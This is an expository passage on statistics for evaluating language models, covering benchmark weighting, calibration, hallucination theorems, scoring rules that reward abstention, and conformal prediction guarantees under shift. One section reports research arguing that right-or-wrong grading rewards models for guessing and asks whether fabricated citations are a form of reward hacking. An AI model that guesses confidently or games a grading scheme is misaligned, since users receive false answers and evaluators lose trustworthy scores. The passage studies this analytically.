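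When two models answer the same questions, the difference between their scores is more precise than one would estimate from their separate intervals, because the models tend to get the same questions wrong. If each score has a standard error of 4 points and the question-by-question scores have a correlation of 0.5, the difference has a standard error of 4 points, compared with 5.7 if the models had answered separate sets of questions.

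### What a benchmark or a log represents

These formulas assume random draws, but benchmark questions are rarely drawn at random from a larger set. Experts write them or collect them from old exams, and often discard those that current models answer easily. The population is then a hypothetical one from which these questions would be a random sample, and Fisher's question of what that population is arises again. A correctly computed interval for accuracy on olympiad problems may give no information about accuracy on a farmer's tax questions.

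In *Measuring GEO Visibility*, Martinez (2026) examines this problem for companies that measure how often AI systems mention their brands. Like accuracy, a visibility score is a weighted average over prompts, so the same algebra applies. Martinez distinguishes benchmarks that compare systems on fixed cases, panels that weight cases by someone's priorities, and estimates of actual use. Presenting a benchmark or panel as an estimate of use is misleading.

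The weights can matter more than the sampling error. Martinez used published figures for three groups of prompts to recalculate how often a search produced an AI-generated answer. One set of weights gave 39.7% and another gave 70.5%, although the rates within each group were the same. In a hypothetical example, system A succeeds on 30% of open-ended requests and 90% of requests to verify something specific, while system B succeeds on 50% and 60%. If a fifth of requests are open-ended, A leads 78% to 58%. If four-fifths are, B leads 52% to 42%. B leads once open-ended requests exceed 60% of the total. If A were better at both kinds of request, it would lead under any weights.

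In a log of real prompts, users supply the weights, but the log covers one product over one period, and perhaps only users who agreed to have their conversations stored. Meng's identity therefore applies to the log as it did to web pages. Removing duplicates again changes the population, because each distinct question then counts once however many people asked it.

When nobody knows the right weights, Martinez recommends reporting the range of scores that reasonable weights produce. If open-ended requests make up anything from 20% to 80% of use, A's score ranges from 42% to 78% and B's from 52% to 58%. A's lead over B ranges from −10 to +20 points. Subtracting one range from the other would give −16 to +26, which is too wide because it pairs A's score under one mix with B's under another.

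### Calibration and the mix of questions

Many systems attach a confidence to each answer. Write $C$ for that number. A system is calibrated over a question population if, for every value $c$ that it uses,

$$P(\text{correct} \mid C = c) = c$$

The statistician Philip Dawid illustrated calibration in 1982 with a weather forecaster. It should rain on about 30% of the days for which the forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. A forecaster who gives the annual average chance of rain every day is also calibrated, so a calibrated forecast can still be useless.

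To measure how far a system is from calibration, researchers sort its answers into bins by confidence. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\, \big|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\big|$$

Suppose a system gives 600 answers with confidence 0.9, of which 480 are right, and 400 with confidence 0.6, of which 260 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0.05, so the error, weighted by each group's share of the answers, is $0.6 \times 0.10 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.08$. This measure needs a lot of data because chance gaps don't cancel once we take absolute values. If a perfectly calibrated system answers only ten questions in each of ten bins, all with confidences near 0.8, its measured error will average about 0.10.

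The question mix is a more basic difficulty. Suppose a model displays 0.8 on every geography question and every tax question, and that it is right on 90% of the geography and 50% of the tax. If geography makes up a share $w$ of the questions, the model is calibrated only when

$$0.9w + 0.5(1-w) = 0.8$$

which gives $w = 0.75$.

| Geography / tax | Accuracy when the model displays 0.8 | Calibration error |
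|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 90% | 0.10 |
| 75 / 25 | 80% | 0 |
| 50 / 50 | 70% | 0.10 |
| 0 / 100 | 50% | 0.30 |

The model is the same in every row, yet a developer who tested it on the 75/25 mix could truthfully call it calibrated, while an accountant who used it only for tax questions would find it wrong half the time. A calibration error therefore means little unless the question set is reported with it.

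### Which group does one answer belong to?

The accountant asks whether a client can deduct the cost of a fence, and the model answers yes with confidence 0.8. The question belongs to many groups, including all questions the model is asked, tax questions, Australian tax questions, and questions about farms. The model's accuracy may differ between these groups, and its answer doesn't determine which group's accuracy applies to this question. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. John Venn discussed it in the nineteenth century, and Hans Reichenbach later recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist.

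Reichenbach's rule involves a trade-off between a narrow class and a precise estimate. With 1,000 marked tax questions and an accuracy of 50%, the 95% interval is about 3 points either side. If only 40 of them concern farms, the interval for farms is about 15 points either side, and four questions about fences give almost no information. The narrowest class contains only the question being asked. Accuracy for that class is the share of the model's repeated answers that are right, which nobody can calculate without knowing the right answer.

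Some researchers require confidence to be calibrated within each of several groups of questions, a property called multicalibration. In the example, the model would have to display 0.9 for geography and 0.5 for tax. But someone has to list the groups and collect enough graded answers in each, and there will always be a finer group that nobody listed.

The right class of questions to average over also depends on the decision. The developer of a general chatbot, who has to choose one warning for all users, can reasonably average over all their questions. The accountant should use tax questions, so the 50% figure is better evidence for her than the displayed 80%, even though the 80% is correct on average. A single answer has no probability of being right until a class is chosen, unless one adopts the Bayesian view and treats the number as someone's betting price. Guarantees from a calibration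 set, a collection of questions with known answers, normally hold only on average too.

### Facts that appear once

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) prove that a certain kind of calibration forces a model to produce falsehoods. Their theorem concerns arbitrary facts, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday, which nobody could work out from other facts.

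The setting is deliberately favorable to the model. Documents are independent draws from an unchanging text distribution, each contains at most one such fact, and every fact in them is true. False statements of this type vastly outnumber true ones. The strongest assumption is regularity. Given the training data, every lunch it doesn't mention must be equally likely to be real and have the same expected frequency in text. Weaker versions of the theorem allow limited departures from this. The model generates text without a prompt.

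Calibration here compares the model with text. Take all the statements that the model generates with about the same probability $z$. Their average probability in the text distribution must also be about $z$. The bound holds with probability at least 99%:

$$\text{false rate} \;\ge\; \widehat{MF} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{falsehoods}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of training documents, and $\widehat{MF}$ is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by $n$. Suppose a million posts describe lunches, half a million of those lunches appear once, and there are a million false lunches for every true one. A perfectly calibrated model then invents at least about 49% of the lunches it describes ($0.5 - 0.0003 - 0.007$).

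The Good-Turing rule uses the number of facts seen once to estimate what fraction of future posts will describe a lunch that is missing from the training data. Here the estimate is about half, so a calibrated model has to give unseen lunches a total probability of about 50%. It can't distinguish the real ones from the false ones, so it spreads that probability over all of them, and nearly all of them are false.

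Kalai and Vempala also show that the bound can't be made much tighter. A program could memorise the observed facts, state one of them half the time, and otherwise pick an unseen statement at random. It would be nearly calibrated, and its rate of false statements would be at most $\widehat{MF}$.

The theorem doesn't explain why models get arithmetic wrong, because sums follow rules. It also doesn't explain the invented references to books and articles that chatbots are notorious for, because most publications are listed in several places. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as a possible cause. They also say the result doesn't make falsehoods inevitable, because post-training can reduce them, though it makes calibration worse.

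The paper's title is easy to misread because calibration in its theorem concerns how often statements occur in text, whereas a weather forecaster's calibration concerns how often the forecasts come true. A chatbot that answered "I don't know" to every question about lunches would be badly miscalibrated as a model of text but would never mislead anyone. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a system that displays accurate confidences must invent facts.

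Removing duplicates from a corpus can raise $\widehat{MF}$, because a fact that appeared on 60 copies of a page may appear only once afterwards. But the remaining documents are no longer independent draws, so the share of facts seen once is no longer a good estimate of what is missing.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the result to prompts and to models that can decline to answer. They relate producing true statements to the easier task of recognising them. Let $V$ be the valid statements and $E$ the errors, and use the model as a classifier that accepts any statement to which it gives a probability above $1/|E|$. The test set is half valid statements, drawn from error-free training text, and half errors, drawn evenly. If $\text{err}_{\text{class}}$ is the classifier's error rate, the model generates errors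 at a rate of at least

$$2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where $\delta$ is the gap between the probability that the model gives to all accepted statements and the probability that they have in the text.

The proof starts from twice the classifier's error rate, which equals the share of errors it accepts plus the probability, in the text, of the valid statements it rejects. Each accepted error has a model probability above $1/|E|$, so the share of accepted errors is smaller than the model's total probability for those errors. The text's probability for rejected statements is within $\delta$ of the model's. The rejected statements consist of the rejected errors and at most $|V|$ valid statements, each with a model probability of at most $1/|E|$. Twice the error rate is therefore at most the model's probability for all errors plus $|V|/|E| + \delta$.

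For arbitrary facts, the minimum error rate is again roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This figure applies to a population of questions in which people ask about each birthday as often as the training text mentions it, which Kalai and colleagues admit is unrealistic. Users who asked mostly about obscure people would presumably see more errors.

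This explains where errors come from, but not why they remain after developers have had years to train them away. Kalai and colleagues blame grading. They looked at ten popular benchmarks, including the science test GPQA and the programming test SWE-bench, and found that nine marked each answer right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know", so a guess could score higher than admitting uncertainty but never lower.

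They propose stating a confidence target $t$ in each question and subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability $p$ of being right then has an expected score of

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if $p > t$. At $t = 0.75$ the penalty is 3 points. Under ordinary grading, the geography-and-tax model scores 0.80 by answering everything and 0.675 by declining all tax questions. With the penalty, answering everything scores $0.8 - 3 \times 0.2 = 0.20$, and declining the tax questions scores $0.675 - 3 \times 0.075 = 0.45$. The better policy depends entirely on the marking scheme, which is why they want the question to include it.

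The journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds evidence from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three-quarters wrong, yet its accuracy was slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which often declined to answer and made many fewer errors. The researchers also had Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answer each question twice and decline if the answers disagreed. This reduced both errors and accuracy for all four models, so a developer who judged by accuracy alone would have rejected the change.

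In reply, *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the idea that models guess. It argues that a model never chooses between answering and declining because it only computes the next token, so rewards can change its style but not the need to generate something. But "I don't know" is also a series of tokens, which training can make more or less probable. The contrast between o4-mini and GPT-5-mini suggests that models differ a great deal in how often they produce it.

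Another reply is that errors are unavoidable in principle. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no computable model can agree with the truth on every possible input. OpenAI's summary of its research, *Why language models hallucinate*, argues that falsehoods are avoidable because a model can abstain. Both can be right, as an example from Kalai and colleagues shows. They describe a system that answers only what it can find in a database of known answers or work out with a calculator, and declines everything else. It never states a falsehood, but it also fails to give the true answer to most questions, which presumably counts as disagreement under Xu's definition.

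It is harder to establish whether grading that rewards guesses causes errors. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but don't separate them in an experiment. It compares requests about obscure but real publications with requests that have no answer. The model is about equally unable to retrieve the information in both cases, but the honest response differs. *The System Hallucination Scale* suggests alignment as another possible cause, since human raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Grading is plausibly one cause, but the SimpleQA results show only that the incentive to guess exists, not how much of the error rate it causes.

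### Confidence in probabilities, numbers and words

The best-known evidence on the calibration of token probabilities comes from OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report. On a subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the pretrained model's probabilities for options A to D had an expected calibration error of 0.007. After reinforcement learning, the error was 0.074. One would expect this increase, since pretraining favours matching the frequencies in text and reinforcement learning does not.

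The method suits current models less well than it suited GPT-4, an older model, because current models usually write out their reasoning before they answer. That reasoning has often already settled which option comes next, so the probability of the final token can be close to 1 even if another run of the same model would have reached a different option.

A system can instead state its confidence as a number, and developers can reward it for doing so accurately. In 2025 Mehul Damani and colleagues proposed giving a point for a correct answer and subtracting the squared gap between the stated confidence $c$ and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

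$$p - p(1-c)^2 - (1-p)c^2$$

The expected reward is largest at $c = p$, where it equals $p^2$, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right. Damani and colleagues reported that this reward improved calibration with no loss of accuracy, including on datasets outside the training set, while ordinary right-or-wrong rewards made calibration worse.

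The squared penalty can differ between models that have the same calibration error. On the 75/25 mix, a model that always states 0.8 and one that states 0.9 for geography and 0.5 for tax both have a calibration error of zero, but the first has an average penalty of 0.16 and the second 0.13. Training with this reward therefore favours telling the two kinds of question apart. If the model can't do that, the best single number to state is its average accuracy over the training questions, which will be wrong for users who ask a different mix.

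Words for probability are less precise than numbers, and people disagree about what they mean. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) compared the probabilities that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 attached to 17 such expressions with the answers of 123 people. GPT-4's probabilities differed detectably from the human ones for 12 of the expressions. Its median for "likely" was 15 percentage points from the human median, though the two agreed on "almost certain". Its median for "we doubt" differed by 40 points between Chinese and English prompts.

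A model could use "likely" in its own way and still be informative if the word always indicated the same level of confidence. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models on 11 datasets. They measured a model's confidence in a sentence by the share of its other sampled answers that didn't contradict it, then averaged this confidence for each hedging phrase. For GPT-5, a phrase's average differed from the confidence of individual sentences by 0.11 on new questions from the same dataset and by 0.26 on another dataset. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the differences were 0.08 and 0.12, but its phrases covered a narrow range of confidence, which makes small errors easier to achieve.

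Much of the models' apparent consistency in ranking their phrases came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. For Qwen3-32B, the average rank correlation between datasets was 0.88, but it fell to 0.27 when Liu and Cohan left out sentences with no hedge. Knowing how a model uses "likely" on trivia questions therefore helps rather little in interpreting the word on medical ones. The results also don't show how often a "likely" answer is true, because Liu and Cohan measured agreement between a model's own answers.

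Recent scores for abstention also depend on which questions go into the average. The website Live in the Future reports that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, answered 57% of questions correctly on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. This was the highest score at the time, but the model's hallucination rate was nearly nine in ten. That rate is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that weren't correct, so GPT-5.5 was wrong on roughly 38% of all questions and declined only about 5%.

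The denominator differs between models because it consists of the questions each model failed to answer correctly. Suppose another model answers 20% of the questions correctly, answers 40% incorrectly and declines 40%. Its hallucination rate is 50%, far lower than GPT-5.5's, even though it answers slightly more of the same questions incorrectly.

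## Prediction sets and guarantees from a calibration set

An accuracy of 57% describes a whole population of questions, but a user with one question wants to know which answers to take seriously. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, uses a calibration set of questions with known answers, held back from training by the developer, to return a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability.

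### Ninety-nine questions and one threshold

Suppose a developer wants sets that miss the right answer to a multiple-choice question at most 10% of the time, and has 99 calibration questions. The usual version of the method, split conformal prediction, has three steps:

1. Score every calibration question. A common score is 1 minus the probability that the model gives to the right answer, so high scores belong to questions on which the model did badly.
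2. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. Say it is 0.85.
3. For a new question, work out the score that each option would have if it were right, and return every option that scores 0.85 or less.

The prediction set contains the options with a probability of at least 0.15. If the model gives Canberra 0.70, Sydney 0.20 and Melbourne 0.10, the set contains Canberra and Sydney. If it gives Sydney 0.95, the set contains only Sydney and omits the correct answer, Canberra. The developer has accepted errors like this on 10% of questions.

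The proof compares the new question's score, computed with its unknown right answer, with the other 99. If all 100 questions are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. (Ties can only raise the coverage, so assume there are none.) If its rank is 90 or less, at most 89 calibration scores are below it, so it can't exceed the 90th smallest of them, and the set contains the right answer. If its rank is 91 or more, at least 90 calibration scores are below it, and the set misses. Therefore

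$$P(\text{the set contains the right answer}) = P(\text{rank} \le 90) = \frac{90}{100}$$

With $n$ calibration questions and an error rate of $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest score, where $k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$, and the coverage is $k/(n+1)$. If $k$ is larger than $n$, the set must contain every possible answer. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) encountered this case with 82 programming tasks and a 1% error rate, which give $k = 83$.

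The proof assumes nothing about the training corpus, the network or the quality of its probabilities. The 90% coverage guarantee would hold even if the corpus were a badly skewed sample of the web, with Sydney named as the capital on 60 copied pages. A poor model produces larger sets. One that gave all options the same probability would score every four-option question 0.75, and every set would contain all four options. The guarantee can fail, however, if the training corpus includes the calibration questions but not the users' questions. The model would then do better on the calibration questions than on the users' questions, and the threshold would be too low.

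The argument requires only 100 exchangeable questions, whereas de Finetti's theorem requires an infinite sequence. Questions drawn at random from a finite list are exchangeable, so the developer doesn't have to imagine a superpopulation. However, the 90% coverage is an average over the choice of both the calibration set and the new question. When the 99 calibration questions are drawn from a large population, the true coverage varies around 90% from one calibration set to another, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points.

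### Sets of sampled answers

Free text has no list of options to score, so *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) builds prediction sets from answers sampled from the model. The software draws answers one at a time, discards those that look poor or repeat an earlier one, and stops when a confidence score for the whole set is high enough. The calibration set determines the cut-offs. They can be chosen so that, for example, with 95% probability over the choice of calibration set, at least 90% of new prompts get a set with at least one acceptable answer. In one example, a model writes three reports on a chest X-ray, and the first two describe abnormalities that aren't there. A set of all three would satisfy the guarantee because the third is acceptable, but a reader couldn't tell from the guarantee which report that is.

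A set of samples also can't contain an answer the model never produced. Azizi (2026), in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, drew 50 answers to each question and aimed for 90% coverage. For Qwen3-8B on the short factual questions of SimpleQA, coverage was 36.7%. This was exactly the share of test questions for which at least one of the 50 answers matched the reference, so no threshold could have raised it. The larger Qwen3-32B produced a match for about the same share of questions.

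The 90% guarantee can therefore hold only for questions where a right answer is among the samples, and a user can't tell which questions those are. Azizi trained a classifier to predict them from the question alone. Coverage averaged 74% on the questions it selected, compared with 65% overall. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (2026) addresses the same limit by calculating the lowest error rate that sampling can achieve and giving guarantees only for targets above it.

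### Removing doubtful claims

If a user wants a single answer, a system can remove the doubtful parts. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, had GPT-4 write an answer and split it into separate claims. The practical scoring method that performed best counted how many of five further answers also contained each claim.

Suppose a biography has four claims with scores of 5, 4, 2 and 1, and the claim that scored 2 is false. Keeping only claims that score above 2 leaves no errors, so the biography's calibration score is 2. With 99 biographies and a 10% error rate, the threshold is again the 90th smallest score. A new biography's score is at or below this threshold with at least 90% probability, and when it is, every claim above the threshold is true.

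The guarantee is about the probability that the whole filtered answer contains no false claims. This is stricter than requiring 90% of claims to be true, because a single false claim counts as a failure. An empty answer counts as a success.

Mohri and Hashimoto checked GPT-4's answers to 50 prompts from each of three datasets by hand:

| Task | Answers with no false claim, before filtering | After filtering | Claims removed |
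|---|---|---|---|
| Short biographies | 25–30% | about 80% | about half |
| Questions typed into Google | 78% | about 93% | about a quarter |
| Mathematics problems | 75% | about 90% | about a tenth |

Filtering can leave little detail. One biography of Zamfir Ralli-Arbore described him as a political activist and historian, named his party and described his campaigns. After filtering, the only remaining claims were that he was a Romanian political activist from Bessarabia, was born in 1848 and died in 1933. Filtering also suits lists of facts better than arguments, because a later step in an argument may depend on one that the filter has removed. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore requires the remaining steps to support one another.

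The guaranteed event depends on how claims are judged true or false. Mohri and Hashimoto checked claims with Google and accepted subjective ones. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, needed labels for thousands of medical answers, so they had GPT-3.5-Turbo judge whether a reference answer, written by a person or another language model, supported each claim. Strictly, their guarantee is about agreement with GPT-3.5-Turbo's judgments. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that such guarantees are relative to the reference judgment and don't make any individual answer certain.

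### Declining to answer

A system can also give a single answer or decline to answer, depending on an uncertainty score such as semantic entropy. In *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, Dong and Shinnou (2026) set the cut-off with confidence limits instead of a rank. For each candidate cut-off, they count the errors among the calibration answers that pass it and compute an upper limit on the true error rate. They use the most permissive cut-off whose upper limit is within the target error rate.

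Trying many cut-offs increases the chance that one looks good by luck, so each candidate gets a share of the allowed risk. With ten candidates and an overall confidence of 95%, each upper limit on the error rate has to hold with 99.5% confidence. If 100 calibration answers pass a cut-off and two are wrong, the limit is 8.9%, which meets a 10% target, but a third wrong answer raises it to 10.5%. If no candidate meets the target, the method returns no cut-off. The proof requires developers to fix the candidates in advance and divide the allowed risk among them. It doesn't cover the algorithm as printed, which tries every observed score with the full allowed risk.

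This guarantee covers only the error rate among the answers the system gives, so a system can meet it by answering few questions. The model that is right on 90% of geography questions and 50% of tax questions could meet a 15% error target by declining all the tax questions. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also gives a guarantee on the probability of answering. They report that 75% of the answers given were correct.

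The term "coverage" can be confusing in this literature. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026), as in most work on selective answering, it means the share of questions that the system answers. Coverage can therefore be high even when most of the answers are wrong.

### Coverage on average and for one prompt

Marginal coverage of 90%, meaning coverage averaged over all questions, can hide large differences between topics. Suppose three-quarters of calibration questions are about geography and one-quarter about tax. If the prediction sets contain the right answer for 98% of geography questions and 66% of tax questions, average coverage is $0.75 \times 0.98 + 0.25 \times 0.66 = 0.90$. The guarantee holds even though the sets for tax questions omit the right answer about a third of the time.

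Cherian and colleagues found that, in biographies of 8,516 people with Wikipedia pages, coverage under a single threshold varied with the number of views a page had received. Coverage was lower for people who were probably rare in the training text. Gaps in the web corpus can therefore affect which users get the errors, even though the proof of the guarantee requires no assumptions about that corpus.

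The simplest remedy is a separate threshold for each group. Cherian and colleagues use a more flexible version in which the threshold is a weighted sum of the prompt's features, fitted by quantile regression. If the features indicate membership of groups, a randomised form of the threshold gives

$$P(\text{the filtered answer is acceptable} \mid \text{the prompt is in } G) = 1 - \alpha$$

for every listed group $G$, even if the groups overlap. In the biographies, where they counted up to three false claims as acceptable, this kept more claims about popular subjects and fewer about obscure ones.

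On medical questions, learning a better way to combine four claim scores raised the average share of claims that survived at the 90% level from 24% to 39%. Because this still removes most claims, a second approach fixes the share to keep and lets the probability vary. When GPT-3.5-Turbo answered a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, the 90% level removed nearly everything, while a 63% level kept almost the whole answer. Across the medical questions, this approach aimed to keep at least 70% of claims and gave probabilities between 50% and 85%, calibrated within groups of similar prompts.

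Coverage of 90% for each individual prompt would be better still, but no useful method can guarantee this without further assumptions. If a prompt is so unusual that it almost certainly isn't in the calibration set, the calibration data would look the same whatever its right answer was, and the method would return the same sets with the same probabilities. To guarantee 90% coverage for every possible right answer, the method must therefore include each conceivable answer at least 90% of the time. With six options, the set for that prompt would contain at least 5.4 of them on average. For a numerical answer, the interval would have infinite expected length, as *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) explains.

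Strictly, the theorem covers prompts with continuous features, such as the coordinates that software uses to represent their meaning. The argument is almost as strong for any prompt with a one-in-a-billion chance of being asked. It doesn't apply to groups that recur often, which is why group guarantees are possible. But even some relaxed versions of the target are hard to reach, according to work cited in *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025). A group with its own threshold also needs at least nine calibration prompts at a 10% error rate, or 99 at 1%, before its sets can exclude anything.

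### When users ask something else

If the developer keeps the threshold from the geography-and-tax example and the share of geography questions changes to $w$, average coverage becomes $0.98w + 0.66(1-w)$. Coverage falls from 90% to 82% when the two subjects are equally common, and to 74% when three-quarters of questions are about tax.

One remedy is to reweight the calibration questions by a density ratio $r(x)$, which is how common a prompt is among users divided by how common it is in the calibration population. If geography makes up 75% of the calibration population but 25% of user prompts, and tax makes up the rest of each, the ratio is 1/3 for geography and 3 for tax. Suppose the calibration set has 75 geography and 24 tax questions. Their total weights are 25 and 72, and a new tax question adds 3, for a total of 100. The threshold is the smallest score for which the calibration questions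 scoring at or below it have a combined weight of at least 90. The new question's score is still unknown, so the method treats it as infinite.

This resembles weighting voters by inclusion probability and has similar conditions. Someone has to know the ratio, and every kind of prompt that users ask must have had some chance of entering the calibration set. The right answer to a given prompt must also not have changed. Reweighting reduces accuracy too, since the 99 reweighted questions provide only as much information as about 42 equally weighted ones.

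For text, the ratio is rarely known. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) estimated it in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* by converting prompts to lists of 384 numbers and training a classifier to distinguish calibration prompts from users' prompts. They calibrated 16 open models on one subject and tested them on another, for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. With the standard method and a 90% target, every model's coverage was well below 90% on some pairs, and several models missed the target on more than half. Reweighting raised every model's median coverage and made the sets only modestly larger. However, the theoretical guarantee with reweighting is 90% minus a gap that depends on how differently the scores behave in the two subjects, and measuring that gap requires answers from the new subject.

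If right answers arrive soon after each prediction, the developer can adjust the threshold as the system runs. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed this rule in 2021:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{miss}_t)$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is the error rate used to set the threshold for prompt $t$, and $\text{miss}_t$ is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise. With a 10% target and $\gamma = 0.01$, each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.009, which enlarges later sets, and each success raises it by 0.001. Nine successes cancel one miss, so the long-run share of misses approaches 10% for any sequence of prompts, exchangeable or not. The share differs from 10% by at most 91 divided by the number of prompts, or about 9 percentage points after 1,000 prompts and 0.9 after 10,000. The guarantee is an average over time, so a high miss rate on tax questions one week can be offset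 by a low one on geography questions in another. The method also needs a steady supply of known right answers to check the sets against, which most chatbots don't have.

Setting a separate threshold for each group keeps overall coverage at 90% under any change in the mix of groups, because each group has 90% coverage by itself. This requires the system to recognise a prompt's group, and the prompts within each group must still resemble that group's calibration prompts.

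### When the model changes

A change to the model can break the guarantee while the questions stay the same. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Continual Calibration*, fine-tuned models on one task after another and kept the old thresholds. In the most pronounced case, coverage fell from 92% to 61% while accuracy stayed within three points of its starting value, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have noticed little. For Llama-3 8B on a mixed series of tasks, they compared several ways of updating the threshold:

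| Threshold used after fine-tuning | Coverage lost, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Old threshold | 33.1 |
| One threshold, fitted to the latest task | 12.8 |
| One threshold, fitted to all tasks together | 5.6 |
| One per task, from 200 examples each | 1.8 |
| One per task, from 1,000 new examples each | 1.1 |

The pooled threshold guarantees coverage only for the mixture of tasks, just as the geography-and-tax threshold did.

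Changing only the settings used to run a model can greatly reduce coverage. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) kept the questions and the trained weights fixed and varied the temperature and the numerical precision of the weights. On the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro, eight small models had an average coverage of 90.2% when the settings matched those used in calibration. When the settings differed, coverage averaged 63.9%, and 50.8% in the worst case.

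The capital example shows how this can happen. At a temperature of 1, the threshold of 0.85 keeps Canberra and Sydney. At 0.5, Sydney's probability falls from 0.20 to 0.07, so the set contains only Canberra. On a question where the model's second choice is right, the lower temperature would remove the correct answer from the set. Doula and Mühlhäuser found that the same mismatch could also have a mild effect or raise coverage above the target. As one remedy, they calibrate separately for each setting on a list and use the largest threshold. This restores the guarantee for those settings, but the sets can be larger than necessary.

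Claim removal has similar problems. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested it on models that answer with the help of reference documents. When they set the threshold with claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to a smaller model's claims, the share of error-free answers could fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics. That share also dropped sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims to the calibration set brought the share back to the target, but it did not make the scores better at telling true claims from false ones, and many more answers ended up empty.

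### A smaller population problem

Conformal prediction arguably moves the population problem from the training corpus to the calibration set. The web no longer has to be a sample from any population, but the calibration prompts and the user's prompt have to be exchangeable, and anyone using the method has to specify a population for which they are. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) warns against quoting certified error bounds without the exchangeability assumption.

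Developers can choose, document and refresh a calibration set, which is a substantial advantage. Nobody can draw a random sample of everything people might have written, but an accounting firm can draw 200 questions at random from last month's log and have its accountants answer them. It can then publish the threshold with the dates, model version, temperature and marking rules. For questions like those in the log, the true coverage will usually be within about 4 percentage points of 90%. By Meng's identity, a billion web pages can be only as informative as 1,100 random ones, so it is worth giving up size to get a random sample of the right population.

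But the firm's accountants may be unable to answer some of the 200 questions. If they leave those out, the calibration questions will be easier than those in the log, and coverage on the hardest questions will remain unknown. The guarantee applies to last month's questions, and extends to next month's only if the clients, tax rules and model stay much the same.

Refreshing the calibration set lets the firm check that assumption. Before fitting a new threshold, the firm can apply the old one to the 200 new questions and count how many prediction sets contain the right answer. If nothing has changed, the count should be about 180, with a standard deviation of about 6 after accounting for sampling variation in both the old and new questions. A count of 165 would be good evidence that the old guarantee no longer holds.

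## Human populations measured with the help of a model

Many studies use a language model only to measure people or documents, unlike the accounting firm's study, which was about its own chatbot. A government might use a model to estimate how many adults support a policy, or a consumer agency might use one to estimate how many complaints concern safety. The parameters of these populations don't depend on language models, so a model's mistakes are measurement errors, and researchers have to estimate their size.

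### Correcting a model's labels

Suppose the agency has a huge archive of complaints and wants to know what share a trained reader would classify as being about safety. A model classifies 10,000 complaints drawn at random and labels 62% of them positive. The usual formula gives a margin of about 1 percentage point, but this interval is for the share of the archive that the model would label positive. To learn about the readers' share, the agency draws another 400 complaints at random and has both the model and a reader classify them:

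| | Reader: safety | Reader: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: safety | 192 | 48 | 240 |
| Model: other | 16 | 144 | 160 |
| Total | 208 | 192 | 400 |

On these 400, the model's share is 60% and the readers' share is 52%. Write $Y$ for the reader's label and $f$ for the model's, with 1 for safety and 0 for anything else. Since $Y = f + (Y - f)$,

$$E[Y] = E[f] + E[Y - f]$$

for any model, however bad. The agency can estimate the first term cheaply from the $M = 10{,}000$ complaints and the second from the $n = 400$:

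$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (Y_i - f_i) = 0.62 + \frac{16 - 48}{400} = 0.54$$

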